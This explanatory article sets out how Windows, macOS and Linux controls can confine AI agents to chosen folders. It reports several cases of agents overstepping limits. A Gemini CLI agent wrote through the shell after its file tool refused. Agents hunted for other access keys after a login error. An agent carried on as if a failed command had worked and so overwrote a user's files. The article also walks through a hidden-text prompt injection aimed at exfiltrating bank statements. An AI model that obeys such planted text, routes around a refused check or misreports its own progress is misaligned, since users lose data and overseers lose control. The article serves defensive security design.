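# Operating-system controls on what an AI agent can read, write and send

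## What can an AI agent reach on a computer, and where can the operating system intervene?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) use the programmer Simon Willison's definition: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The software around the model, called the harness, passes it the user's request and a list of tools. When the model replies with a tool call, such as a request to read a file, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. The model produces only text, so only the harness, or a program acting at the harness's request, can open a file or send a message.

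Windows, macOS and Linux can all limit what those programs read, write and send. Vendors first used most of these limits on coding agents, which write and run software for programmers. They now also sell assistants for documents, mail and forms. One of these, Anthropic's Cowork, reads, edits and creates files on its own in a specific folder that the user gives it access to, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026). OpenAI's ChatGPT Work also uses local files, as well as desktop applications.

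"Non-coding" here describes the task the user gives the agent, which may still run code to complete it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Cowork feature brings Claude Code's agent capabilities to people* reports that Cowork runs on the same foundation as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If a bookkeeper asks for a column of totals, the model may well write a short script to calculate them, which the harness runs without showing the bookkeeper.

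Suppose a small firm has an assistant that reads supplier invoices in one folder, updates a ledger and mails a summary to the accountant. One invoice contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to find the firm's bank statements and send them to an outside address. A person can't see the instruction, but the harness extracts it with the rest of the text. If the model obeys, the instruction is a prompt injection, which means text in a document, page or message that the model wrongly follows as an instruction.

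According to *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a model is open to this because it receives the vendor's standing instructions, the user's request, tool output and file contents, and cannot tell them apart. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) likewise says that agents "unavoidably conflate instructions and data". Developers train models to resist, but Pirch and colleagues think full resistance is infeasible for the foreseeable future. The remaining question is what the computer can block once a model misbehaves.

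### Accounts, processes and the kernel

People log in to a computer under an account. A process is a running program, and it normally runs under the account of the person who started it. If it starts another process, its child, the child runs under the same account unless a specially privileged program arranges otherwise. The kernel, the core of the operating system, records which account each process runs under and controls the disk and the network hardware. A process can calculate on its own, but to open a file or connect to a server it must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel.

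When the assistant opens an invoice, its process gives the kernel the file's path and requests read or write access. The kernel checks the process's account against the file's access control list (ACL), which specifies what each account may do with the file, and returns either a handle for later reads or an error. A process has very few ways to avoid this check. Pirch and colleagues point out that on Unix-like systems almost every attempt to read stored data goes through a single system call. The exception is memory mapping, which makes a file appear as part of a process's memory, but this also starts with a request to the kernel.

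An agent that a person starts runs under that person's account, so by default it can open roughly what the person can open, including the bank statements and tax returns as well as the invoices. That rule suits a word processor, which opens the files its user picks, but text that an agent has just read can influence which files it opens. Programs under one account are also poorly shielded from each other. In tests on three coding agents, Li and colleagues found that a process could read the environment variables of another process of the same user, where programs often keep passwords and access keys. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes how an agent's tools on cloud servers similarly inherit whatever credentials and network access the surrounding environment holds.

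An access control list (ACL) is a form of discretionary access control, in which a file's owner decides who can access it. It does little to restrict an agent that runs as the owner, because the same entry covers both the person and the agent, and a program with the owner's rights can usually change the list. Under mandatory access control, an administrator writes the policy and the kernel applies it to every process, regardless of what a file's owner wants. SELinux and AppArmor do this on Linux, and an administrator can use them to give one program fewer rights than another under the same account. Windows adds an integrity level to each process, and a process can change an object only if its level is at least as high as the object's.

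Separating the agent from the user doesn't require a system-wide policy. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes a separate account for Copilot Actions, its desktop agent, so that ordinary access control lists (ACLs) can treat the agent and the user differently. A harness can also start its tools in a sandbox, which enforces limits on a process and its children.

### Four routes from the model to the world

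How much any of this helps depends on which process makes the system call, and an agent can act by four routes.

The most direct route is a tool inside the harness. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, local Cowork sessions read and write files and fetch web content natively on the device, and a permission system in the application's own code restricts file access to the folders the user has connected. The kernel still handles the resulting system calls, but they come from the application as a whole, so a kernel policy for that process must also allow everything else the application does, such as saving its settings and contacting the model's servers.

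Scripts and shell commands (the typed instructions programmers use to operate a computer) run in child processes. The harness starts a new process, which then makes its own system calls. These calls bypass any path check inside the file tool, but the kernel still checks them, and a sandbox automatically extends to child processes. Cowork's local sessions run such code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel.

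An agent can also act through another application. If it has the mail program send the summary, for example, the kernel applies the mail program's rights rather than the agent's.

The local kernel cannot control what happens on remote services. Many assistants reach mail or document services through connectors that run on the vendor's servers. If the invoice assistant sends its summary that way, the message travels from the vendor's data centre to the mail provider, and no process on the firm's computer makes a system call for it. Anthropic now runs Cowork sessions in the cloud by default and keeps local execution only for existing desktop deployments. When a cloud session needs a local file, the desktop application reads it from a connected folder and the contents go to Anthropic's servers for processing. The local kernel can still refuse that read, but it cannot control what happens to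 the contents once they reach those servers. OpenAI warns that even when ChatGPT Work runs on the user's computer, messages and task context may end up in cloud storage.

| Route | In the invoice task | Process that makes the system call | What the local kernel can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool inside the harness | The file tool opens an invoice | The agent's application | Files and connections outside the policy for that application |
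| Child process | A script adds up the ledger | The script, with inherited rights | The same, under a policy that can be tighter than the application's |
| Other application | The mail program sends the summary | The mail program | Only what the mail program may not do either |
| Remote service | A connector sends the summary | None on this computer | Nothing, once the data has left |

### Why the cause of a bad action does not matter to the kernel

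An agent can do harm by mistake, through a prompt injection, or because the model pursues an aim of its own. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples of mistakes from an internal log. When a user wrote "cancel my job", the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have been someone else's. Another agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access keys. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not currently see models pursuing their own aims in practice, but that may not hold for later models. Researchers who design permission systems mostly plan for the other two causes. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 such systems. Six have no stated threat model, and most of the others treat the agent as the adversary because injection or error may misdirect it, not because their designers expect malice.

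A kernel check doesn't consider why an agent attempts an operation. It only compares the process, the operation and the path or network address with a policy. If the policy allows access only to the invoice folder and the ledger, an attempt to open the bank statements fails whether the model misread its task, followed the white text or was pursuing a goal of its own.

Unlike a kernel, the auto mode in Anthropic's post tries to interpret actions, using a second model to judge whether the user authorised them. It let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. The two test sets differ in more than the cause of the harm, so we can't conclude much from the gap between the rates. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in the first set, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the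 user had agreed to it, an error a kernel can't make because it doesn't assess consent.

The kernel can't distinguish a good use of a permitted action from a bad one. If an assistant is allowed to write to a ledger, the kernel will accept a false entry as readily as a true one. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes an additional layer above the ordinary kernel and divides responsibilities in roughly the right way. The ordinary kernel still manages memory, devices and low-level isolation, while questions such as which content may enter the model's input need a different mechanism.

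The cause can also matter indirectly. A confused agent may give up after a refusal, whereas one determined to reach an outcome will look for another route. A check is therefore only as useful as its coverage of the possible routes, and *Ring-0 by Default* examines that coverage.

### How agents compare with operating systems

Processors run code at different privilege levels, called rings. The kernel runs at ring 0, with full control of the machine, and ordinary programs run at ring 3. The paper's title is a metaphor, since an agent is still an ordinary program with less privilege than the kernel. But the agent has no lower privilege level inside it for untrusted text, and the harness carries out whatever the model outputs with the user's full authority.

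Li and colleagues argue that a modern agent plays the role of an operating system because it shares files, processes and connections among several activities, controls access to them through tool calls, and keeps state between sessions. They took 116 mechanisms in 19 groups from standard operating-systems textbooks and looked for the counterpart of each in agents. They counted a protection as enforced only if it met three criteria that James Anderson set out in 1972: nothing can bypass it, the program it governs cannot tamper with it, and it is simple enough to verify.

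Of the 116 mechanisms, 11 were "isomorphic", meaning that they work essentially the same way in an agent as in an operating system. Another 26 were "degraded", meaning that the function exists but its protection depends on the model following instructions or on a check that another path bypasses. The largest group, 65 mechanisms (56%), was missing. Most of these were protections, such as privilege levels, resource limits and tamper-proof logs. The remaining 14 had changed in meaning. For instance, an agent's log is a file that the agent can rewrite. Nine of the 116 are also labelled "novel", for problems that operating systems never had.

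Thirteen experiments on three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) tested 25 of the verdicts. In some runs, a script issued the tool calls to test what the harness blocks regardless of the model's choices. In others, a real model did the task, five times per setting. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder even with permission prompts switched off, but a shell command could write to the same place. In all five runs with the real model, the model wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. The model was finishing its task, and no one had injected any instructions. Similarly, the built-in web tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked the destination, but a shell command reached an internal server under all three agents.

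Both results concern checks inside a single tool and do not show a kernel sandbox failing. Codex CLI uses a kernel sandbox in its default mode, and its shell got past the folder limit only in the mode that switches protections off. In the paper's own audit, a sandbox on the host computer meets all three of Anderson's criteria, while rules written into the prompt meet none.

The 56% figure describes the inside of the agent, so sandboxing the agent would not change it, and it doesn't measure how exposed a sandboxed agent is. It also weights every mechanism equally, so a missing debugger counts as much as a missing privilege boundary. Li and colleagues based 84 of the 116 verdicts on their own analysis of documentation and design. They calculate that at least half of the mechanisms would still be missing if those verdicts changed as often as the ones they tested (2 in 25). But they chose which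 verdicts to test partly because documentation couldn't settle them, so that rate may not apply to the other 84.

The experiments tested coding agents in containers, without their interactive interface and with only one model. The finding about the shell should hold for any office assistant whose harness can run commands under the user's account, and should matter less for one that has only a file tool. Pirch and colleagues provide some direct evidence from four assistants that handle mail, calendars and local files: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. They excluded coding agents. All four assistants processed incoming text and enforced file access at the same privilege level. Only NemoClaw, which wraps an existing agent in a secured environment, ran the whole agent in a sandbox.

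## How can an agent be confined to certain folders?

Suppose Anna owns the small firm with the invoice assistant and keeps the bank statements in a folder called Bank, beside Invoices and Ledger. The assistant has obeyed the white text and written a script to open the statements. The script bypasses the harness's file tool, so whether it can open them depends on how the kernel handles one system call.

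### What happens when a process opens a file

When the script tries to read `/home/anna/Bank/march.pdf`, the kernel first looks up which account the script is running under. On Windows, every process has an access token, a kernel record that lists its account, groups and privileges. Linux and macOS keep user and group numbers for the same purpose. A script can't edit these records, so it can't impersonate another account.

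The kernel then resolves the path, which means finding the file it leads to. It starts at the top folder and looks up one name at a time. If a name belongs to a symbolic link, a small file that points to another path, the kernel continues from there. Two dots lead back up to the parent folder, so `/home/anna/Invoices/../Bank/march.pdf` begins with a permitted folder but leads to a bank statement. A harness that checks only the beginning of the path's text would let this through, but the kernel applies its rules to the file at the end of the path. On Linux and macOS, the process also needs permission to pass through each folder on the way. Windows doesn't require this by default.

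The kernel next checks the file's ACL. Most files on Linux and macOS have only a short version of an ACL, with rights for the owner, one group and everyone else. Anna's script runs under her account, so it passes. The kernel then applies any mandatory rules and any sandbox attached to the process. (Windows checks integrity levels before the ACL, but the order doesn't change the result.) If every check passes, the kernel returns a handle and doesn't go through the path again for later reads and writes.

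Within one layer, a single grant is usually enough. Anna, for example, can read a file because she owns it or because she belongs to a group that can read it. When several layers apply, all of them must allow the access. Salaün (2026) states in *Landlock*, the manual for a sandboxing feature of the Linux kernel, that a confined program can open a path only if all its sandbox layers and all the system's other controls allow it.

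An extra layer can therefore only remove rights. A sandbox rule can't give a program access to a file that Anna couldn't open herself, so an operating system can let an ordinary program add a layer without an administrator's permission.

### Windows

The plainest method is to give the agent its own account, as Microsoft does for Copilot Actions. Windows users can't read each other's profile folders by default, so a new account starts with no access to Anna's documents, though it can still run most installed programs. An administrator then opens two folders to it:

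```
create local account InvoiceAgent
C:\Users\Anna\Invoices   add to ACL: InvoiceAgent may read
C:\Users\Anna\Ledger     add to ACL: InvoiceAgent may read and write
C:\Users\Anna\Bank       no entry, so no access
start the assistant's tools as InvoiceAgent
```

The account's permissions control reading as well as writing, and they apply to every program that runs under the account. Two agents under one account have the same rights, so a firm that wants its agents to have different rights needs a separate account for each set.

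A restricted token works on a single process instead. The harness makes a copy of a token, removes some of its rights and starts the script with the copy. David Wiesen, an engineer at OpenAI, used a variety called the write-restricted token when he built the Windows sandbox for Codex, the company's coding agent. As Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, explains, Windows identifies accounts and groups in ACLs by a security identifier (SID), and a program can make up a new SID that belongs to no user. The write-restricted token includes a list of such extra SIDs. When the process tries to write, Windows checks the account as usual and then checks whether the ACL also grants access to at least one SID on the list:

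```
create SID ledger-write, which belongs to no user
C:\Users\Anna\Ledger     add to ACL: ledger-write may write and delete
make a token: owner Anna, write-restricted, extra list [ledger-write]
start the script with this token

write Ledger\2026.xlsx   Anna? yes   ledger-write? yes   -> allowed
write Bank\march.pdf     Anna? yes   ledger-write? no    -> refused
read  Bank\march.pdf     Anna? yes   (no second check)   -> allowed
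```

A write-restricted token under Anna's account protects the statements from changes, but as the last line shows, the script can still read them, and the purpose of the white text was to get them read. Windows also has a stricter restricted token that applies the double check to reads. It is hard to use with arbitrary programs, because a script can't load even the system's files unless the extra list contains a SID with access to them.

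AppContainer, the Windows sandbox for packaged applications, likewise applies two checks, one for the user and one for the container's own identity. A contained program can open only files that grant access to that identity, and can use only the broad capabilities its developer declared, such as network access. Wiesen rejected it for Codex because it suits applications whose needs are known in advance, while a coding agent may call Git, Python, package managers or anything else on the machine. That objection probably applies less to an office assistant that reads invoices and runs short calculations in an interpreter supplied by its vendor, because the vendor can list what the assistant needs. The objection applies again if the assistant can call any program Anna has installed.

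Integrity levels are coarser. Anna could run the script at the low level and relabel Ledger as low, and Windows would then block the script's writes everywhere else. Wiesen considered this design and rejected it because every low-integrity process on the computer could write to the relabelled folder. A more basic problem for the invoice task is that the default rule for files restricts only writing, so the script could still read the statements.

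### macOS

Apple's App Sandbox applies to a whole application. The developer requests it when signing the program, along with a list of permissions called entitlements. The sandboxed application has a private folder and can't open the user's documents until the user picks a file or folder in the standard open dialog. A separate system process displays that dialog and extends the sandbox to include the chosen file or folder. The application can keep this permission for later sessions, and programs it starts inherit the sandbox's limits.

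App Sandbox suits the invoice assistant well if the assistant's vendor has adopted it. Anna selects the Invoices and Ledger folders, and the assistant can't open anything outside them. But the entitlements come with the application, so neither Anna nor the harness can set tighter ones for a single task.

Underneath App Sandbox is Seatbelt, the part of the macOS kernel that enforces such rules. A program can also use Seatbelt directly by writing a profile, a text file of rules, and starting a command under it. The system's command-line tool for this is `sandbox-exec`. In plain words, the profile for the invoice script would read:

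```
refuse everything not listed
allow read           system libraries and the script's own program files
allow read           /Users/anna/Invoices and everything below it
allow read, write    /Users/anna/Ledger and everything below it
run the script under these rules
```

Profiles can match patterns and make exceptions inside a permitted folder. Applying a profile also doesn't change the files themselves. Wiesen contrasts this with Windows, where changing the policy can require slowly rewriting ACLs across a large folder. On macOS, Codex only has to generate a different profile.

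macOS has another layer that concerns privacy rather than confinement. When an application first tries to open certain personal places, such as Documents, Desktop or Downloads, the system shows the user a consent prompt. More sensitive stores, such as the Mail and Messages databases, need a stronger permission called Full Disk Access. According to IBTimes UK's *Apple's MacOS 27.3 May Tighten AI Access*, an application that tries to read such a file without permission gets a refusal, and macOS records the attempt. The application can then appear in the settings list with its switch off, so that its developer need only direct the user there to turn it on.

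On macOS, users grant folder access to an application, and the system generally treats a command as part of the application that started it. If Anna has given her terminal program access to Documents, an agent she starts from the terminal gets that access too. macOS may not ask for permission at all before the agent opens an ordinary folder elsewhere in her home directory, because some of these folders, possibly including Bank, aren't protected.

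The layer also depends on Anna knowing what she agreed to, because the kernel enforces the system's settings even when they differ from what she thinks she chose. Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* reports that in September 2026 the columnist Jason Aten noticed that Meta's Muse application for the Mac, an assistant of the kind considered here, could read his messages although he thought he had denied it permission. Meta replied that he must have granted access. Whoever was right, the settings did not match what Aten thought he had chosen.

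Apple responded in the second test version of macOS 27.3 with a new approval screen for Full Disk Access. The screen warns that the Mac "will not be able to protect your data" from the application and lists what the application could do, including deleting and exporting everything. IBTimes Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* adds that the screen encourages users to grant access to particular folders rather than the entire disk. Users can also require an application to ask each time. The changes apply only to new requests, according to Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026), so an assistant that already has Full Disk Access keeps it until the user removes it. As of November 2026, the public release was expected in December.

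### Linux

On Linux, as on Windows, an administrator can create a separate account for the agent and use ACL entries to give it access to the Invoices and Ledger folders. The account also needs permission to pass through `/home/anna`, because the kernel checks every folder along the path. Two other mechanisms restrict individual processes and don't require an administrator.

A mount attaches a tree of files at some point in the system's folders, the way a USB stick shows up as a folder. Each process has a view of these mounts, called its mount namespace, and normally all processes share one view. The tool bubblewrap starts a program with a fresh view in which only chosen folders appear:

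```
start with an empty file tree
show /usr                  read-only   (programs and libraries)
show /home/anna/Invoices   read-only
show /home/anna/Ledger     writable
start the script inside this tree
```

The Bank folder doesn't exist inside the sandbox, so the script's request fails while the kernel is resolving the path, with the error "no such file" rather than "permission denied". Bubblewrap can also mount a folder as writable and then mount one of its subfolders over it as read-only.

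Bubblewrap builds such a view without administrator rights by using user namespaces, which give a process limited administrative powers inside its own namespace. These powers expose parts of the kernel that ordinary programs can't otherwise reach, so some distributions, including Ubuntu, restrict the feature. Salaün says that namespaces in general can help to build a sandbox, but that they weren't designed for access control, lack fine-grained restrictions, and can create security holes through their complexity.

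Landlock, which Salaün wrote, was made for the job. A program uses it to restrict itself:

```
rules = create a ruleset that controls: read, execute, write, create,

delete, link or rename, truncate
add to rules: /usr                  may read, execute
add to rules: /home/anna/Invoices   may read
add to rules: /home/anna/Ledger     may read, write, create, delete, truncate
give up the ability to gain new privileges
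restrict myself with these rules
run the script
```

A Landlock ruleset begins with a list of the actions it controls. Landlock refuses any listed action unless a later rule grants it for the folder in question, and it doesn't restrict unlisted actions. Without this explicit list, a kernel update that added a new action to those Landlock can control could break old programs.

Each rule then ties some rights to a folder and everything below it. The program opens the folder and passes the kernel the resulting handle, not the folder's name.

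The step about privileges stops a confined script from gaining extra rights by starting another program. Some Unix programs run with their owner's rights, often the administrator's, no matter who starts them. Without this step, the script could start one of these programs and misuse it.

Once the program restricts itself, it can't remove the restriction. It can only add more layers, up to 16 in total, and every child process it starts later inherits them all. A harness usually doesn't confine itself, because it still has to save settings and contact the model. Instead, it starts a child process, which applies the rules to itself and then runs the script. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) uses this order in its sandbox for agent-written code.

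Rules within one Landlock layer can only add permissions. If one rule allows reading `/home/anna`, a narrower rule in the same layer can't block access to the Bank folder inside it. In his manual, Salaün therefore recommends granting rights as far down the folder tree as possible, which Anna would want for the invoice assistant anyway.

Landlock has gained abilities over several years, and programs identify what a kernel supports by a version number for the interface:

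| Landlock version | Linux kernel | What it brought |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.13 | Rules for reading, writing, executing, creating and deleting |
| 2 | 5.19 | Controlled moves and links between folders, which version 1 always refused |
| 3 | 6.2 | Control over truncation, the cutting short of a file |
| 4 | 6.7 | First network rules |
| 5 | 6.10 | Control over special commands to devices |
| 6 | 6.12 | Limits on signals and on one kind of local connection between programs |
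| 7 | 6.15 | Finer control over logging |
| 8 | after 6.18 | One call can restrict every thread of a running program |
| 9 | after 6.18 | Control over connections to local services that have an address in the file tree |
| 10 | after 6.18 | More network rules |

### The mechanisms side by side

| Mechanism | Who can set it | What it binds | How finely it cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account with ACLs (all three systems) | An administrator creates the account; a folder's owner can edit its ACL | Every process under the account | Single files, reading and writing separately |
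| Write-restricted token (Windows) | The harness | A process and its children | Single files, but only for writing |
| AppContainer (Windows) | The developer, or the program that starts the process | A process and its children | Files that grant the container access, plus broad capabilities |
| Integrity level (Windows) | The harness can lower it for a child | A process and its children | A few levels for the whole machine; writing only, by default |
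| App Sandbox (macOS) | The developer; the user adds files and folders | An application and its children | Files and folders that the user picks |
| Seatbelt profile (macOS) | Any program that starts another | A process and its children | Paths and patterns, with exceptions |
| Consent prompts (macOS) | The user | An application and the commands it starts | Certain folders and kinds of data |
| Mount namespace (Linux) | Any program, where the distribution permits it | A process and its children | Files and folders, read-only or writable |
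| Landlock (Linux) | Any program, for itself | The program and its later children | Files and folders, with 17 separate rights but no exceptions |

For an office assistant, the column on binding probably matters most. Limiting Anna's account would also restrict her own work, so the agent needs either a separate account or limits on its processes. A separate account is easier to understand and audit. Process limits don't require an administrator, and a harness can change them from task to task.

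### Open handles, links and old kernels

All these mechanisms check permissions when a process opens a file, and Salaün points out that the kernel doesn't check again at each later read or write. Suppose the harness opens a bank statement to answer a question from Anna, and later starts the invoice script without closing the statement. If the script inherits the handle, it can read the statement even if the policy forbids it. Editing the file's ACL doesn't help, because a process can keep using a handle it already holds. A harness can prevent this by closing all its open handles before it starts a child process.

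The same property is also useful, because an unconfined harness can open one invoice that Anna has approved and pass the handle to a confined script. The script then needs no rule for the folder.

A symbolic link from Invoices to Bank is harmless under a kernel check, because the kernel follows the link and applies the rules for Bank. A hard link can get around folder rules, because it is a second name for the same file and may be in a different folder. An ACL is attached to the file itself, so it applies under either name. Landlock's rules are attached to folders, so if Anna's backup program once created a hard link in Invoices to a bank statement, a script confined to Invoices can read the statement. Landlock stops the confined script from making such a link itself where that would widen its rights, and version 1 refused all links and moves between folders for this reason.

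ACLs have the opposite weakness when people reorganise their files. On Windows, a file moved to another folder on the same disk usually keeps its old ACL. An invoice Anna drags into Bank may therefore remain readable to InvoiceAgent, and a late invoice she moves into a folder the agent can read may be unreadable to it until someone resets the file's permissions.

On Linux, the kernel's age matters a good deal because older kernels have older versions of Landlock. Before version 3, Landlock couldn't block truncation, so a script with no right to write to Bank could still cut every statement in it to zero length, because Anna's account can. Before version 8, in a program with several threads (strands of work that run in parallel), Landlock restricted only the thread that made the call. Before version 9, a confined script could connect to named local services. If such a service opens files on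 request, the kernel checks the service's rights, not the script's.

Salaün's manual recommends that programs check the Landlock version, drop whatever the kernel doesn't support, and enforce the rest. Sandlock requires version 6 and won't start on anything older, because Wang and Zheng don't want a policy to weaken without notice. Salaün's approach suits a PDF viewer that adds Landlock as an extra protection, since partial enforcement does no harm there. But people tend to skip approvals when an agent is sandboxed, which makes a sandbox with silent gaps worse than an error message. The stricter rule therefore seems right for the invoice assistant.

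On the Mac, the future of `sandbox-exec` is uncertain. Apple's manual page labels the command deprecated, meaning that developers shouldn't build on it, and refers them to App Sandbox. When Willison found in April 2025 that Codex used it, he complained that it was poorly documented. Vendors still use Seatbelt. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes an agent sandbox that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, released in October 2026, which also relies on Seatbelt to restrict access to files. App Sandbox can't easily replace `sandbox-exec`, because a harness needs different rules for each task and entitlements are fixed at signing. App Sandbox itself depends on Seatbelt, so Apple is unlikely to remove the kernel part, but it has made no public promise to keep the profile language stable.

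### How Codex combines these mechanisms

OpenAI's coding agent runs on all three systems, so its sandbox needs one policy that works on each of them. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* (November 2026) describes this policy as a permission profile, a set of file and network limits for one session. OpenAI's *Permissions* lists three built-in profiles. One is read-only, one removes the sandbox, and `:workspace` lets the agent change files in the project folder.

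The `:workspace` profile lets the agent write inside the project and in the system's temporary folders. Some project subfolders stay read-only, including `.git`, which can contain small programs that run automatically, and `.codex`, which contains the agent's configuration. If the agent could write to these subfolders, it could loosen its own rules for the next session or plant a command to run later.

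Reading is much less restricted, and the agent can read almost anything that the user can. OpenAI explains that compilers and build tools depend on libraries and settings scattered across the machine, so limiting reads to the project folder would break many ordinary jobs. It admits that files with passwords or access keys may therefore be readable too. Partly to compensate, the profile turns off the network, so the agent can't directly upload what it reads. The agent also can't download a missing library without further permission.

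The reason for allowing broad read access applies to programming. An invoice script needs only an interpreter, a few libraries and two folders. For sorting photographs, OpenAI's example of a non-coding task, the profile lets commands read and modify the Pictures folder and blocks network access. Profiles can also block access to files whose names match a pattern. *Codex Permission Profiles*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives the example of files ending in `.env`, where programmers often keep passwords.

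On macOS, Codex enforces its policy by generating a Seatbelt profile. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) found that on Linux it used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp, a filter on system calls, to restrict network access. By May 2026, when Wiesen's post appeared, OpenAI was naming bubblewrap alongside seccomp. Bubblewrap can express the policy "the project, except `.git`", which Landlock can't, though that may not be why OpenAI made the change.

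Windows took the most work. Wiesen's first version ran each command under the user's own account with a write-restricted token. It created a new security identifier (SID), gave that SID write access to the project folder, and explicitly denied it write access to the protected subfolders. The token listed this SID along with the current login session and the group Everyone, so any other folder that already let Everyone write stayed writable. Setup didn't require an administrator, and the scheme worked for files.

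This design couldn't block network access because Windows Firewall can't match a rule to the extra SID in a token. The firewall can match a rule to an account, but the commands were still running under the user's account. Wiesen accepted that the sandbox would need administrator rights and had Codex create two local sandbox accounts, one that the firewall blocks and one that it doesn't. Commands now run under one of these accounts, with the same kind of write-restricted token. The harness, running as the user, couldn't reliably start a process with a restricted token for a different account, so a small helper program starts first under the sandbox account, makes the token and launches the command.

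The new accounts couldn't read the developer's profile folder, because Windows keeps users out of each other's files. Codex is supposed to read nearly everything, so its setup program adds read permissions to the user's folder and the main program folders. It does this in the background because it can take a while. For the invoice assistant, the Windows restriction would be useful, and the vendor could skip most of this step and open only Invoices and Ledger.

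OpenAI could have avoided much of this with a virtual machine or a container (a packaged environment with its own files). It decided against both because developers' laptops are full of personal tools and settings that take a lot of work to reproduce elsewhere. Wiesen adds that Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's disposable virtual machine, isn't available on the Home edition of Windows. An office assistant needs fewer of these tools and settings, so a virtual machine like the one in Cowork's local sessions may suit it better.

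In Codex, the sandbox limits what commands started by the agent can do, and a separate approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask to exceed those limits. Neither one catches a harmful change inside the permitted folder. OpenAI gives the example of Prettier, a formatting tool that is often stored inside a project. The agent is allowed to write there, so it could add malicious code to the project's copy of Prettier, and Git, which is usually used to track changes, often ignores the folder containing that copy. If the editor runs Prettier the next time the user saves a file, the malicious code runs outside the sandbox with all of the user's permissions.

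## Which files should an agent be given, and what harm remains inside them?

A kernel strictly enforces whatever list of folders it is given, even a careless one. Anna's list was easy to write because it was clear which folders the invoice task needed, but most requests to an office assistant are vaguer. Even if the list is perfect, the agent can still do damage inside those folders, as Codex could with a project's copy of Prettier.

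### How much should an agent be able to read?

The scattered files that justify Codex's broad read access are in the system folders and the home folder. System folders, such as `/usr` on Linux or `C:\Program Files` on Windows, hold programs and libraries. Every account can read them, and they contain little private data. The home folder holds Anna's bank statements, tax returns, saved browser logins and any keys for logging in to other computers. Programmers' tools need both places, since many are installed in the home folder and keep their settings there. Apart from Anna's two folders, an invoice script needs little from the home folder, perhaps a letter template and some fonts.

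Security specialists differ on how strictly to limit reading. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists three mandatory controls for coding agents: blocking network access except to known destinations, blocking writes outside the working folder, and blocking writes to configuration files anywhere. It recommends but does not require blocking reads outside the working folder. Wang and Zheng want a sandbox on a developer's machine to block reads of the rest of the home folder by default.

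NVIDIA's ranking is reasonable for a coding agent with no network access, but an office assistant can usually send out what it reads. The invoice task, for example, ends with an email to the accountant, and whatever the model reads normally goes to the model's provider. Limiting which files the agent can read therefore protects more in office work than in programming, and it probably interferes less with the work.

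When an office assistant needs broad access, the reason is usually the user's request rather than the software. If Anna asks for the lease she signed with her previous landlord, the agent may have to search Documents, Downloads and the desktop. In an Anthropic example for Cowork, the agent sorts more than 180 desktop items into five folders, which requires access to the whole desktop. Windows' agent workspace also gives agents access to entire folders, such as Documents.

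Permitting a short list of folders is safer than granting the home folder and excluding Bank, because a mistake in the list does less harm. If Anna leaves out the folder that holds the lease, the assistant fails to find it and she adds the folder. Granting the home folder would require her to remember every other sensitive file, including the tax return in Downloads and the passport scan on the desktop, and the assistant could read any she forgot.

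### Granting a file by choosing it

With single documents, Anna doesn't need to write a list at all. In an ordinary program, the "Open" dialog runs inside the program, which can already open everything Anna can. Her choice only tells it which file she means. In a design called a powerbox, the program starts without access to her files and the choice itself grants the permission:

1. The confined assistant calls a system service and requests a file.
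2. The service, which runs outside the sandbox with Anna's rights, shows her a dialog.
3. Anna picks `contract.pdf`.
4. The service gives the assistant access to `contract.pdf` and to nothing else.

The assistant can't read the other file names in the dialog, and if Anna cancels, it gets no file. Apple's App Sandbox uses this design for its open dialog, and Windows has a similar file picker for applications in an AppContainer. On Linux, packaged applications can call services called portals. After Anna picks a file, the document portal makes it available under a path such as `/run/user/1000/doc/`, where the application can open it without access to the original folder.

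A powerbox ensures that Anna chooses the file, but she can still choose badly. An application can usually set the dialog's title and starting folder, so an assistant that has followed the white text could use them to request the March statement "to check a payment". The design also fails if the assistant can click in the dialog.

The bigger limitation is that Anna has to know which file she wants. She can't pick the lease if the task is to find it, and she won't pick 180 desktop items one by one. She can choose a folder instead, but then she grants access to everything inside it, including files she has forgotten. Some documents also depend on others. If a workbook takes figures from a second workbook, granting access to only the first breaks the link. As a compromise for searches, the operating system could run the search itself, show Anna the matches and give the agent only those she approves.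 This would work for a handful of leases, but she couldn't practically review five hundred invoices.

### Deletion and overwriting

AI Incident Database's *Report 6120* (2025), a copy of a news article, describes how Gemini CLI overwrote a user's files in July 2025. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, had asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new subfolder. The agent couldn't rename a folder it was inside, so it proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as though it had worked. When the destination doesn't exist, the Windows move command renames the file instead. Each file therefore took the same new name and replaced the one before, until only the last was left.

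This is Gupta's own account. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* presents it as an allegation, and ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse* describes his GitHub post as deleted. If the account is right, no folder limit would have helped, because he had asked the agent to reorganise those files. Finer-grained permissions wouldn't have helped much either. Windows ACLs and Landlock can both let a process create files but not delete them. That would have blocked the moves, since moving a file removes it from its old location, but it would also have blocked the job he requested.

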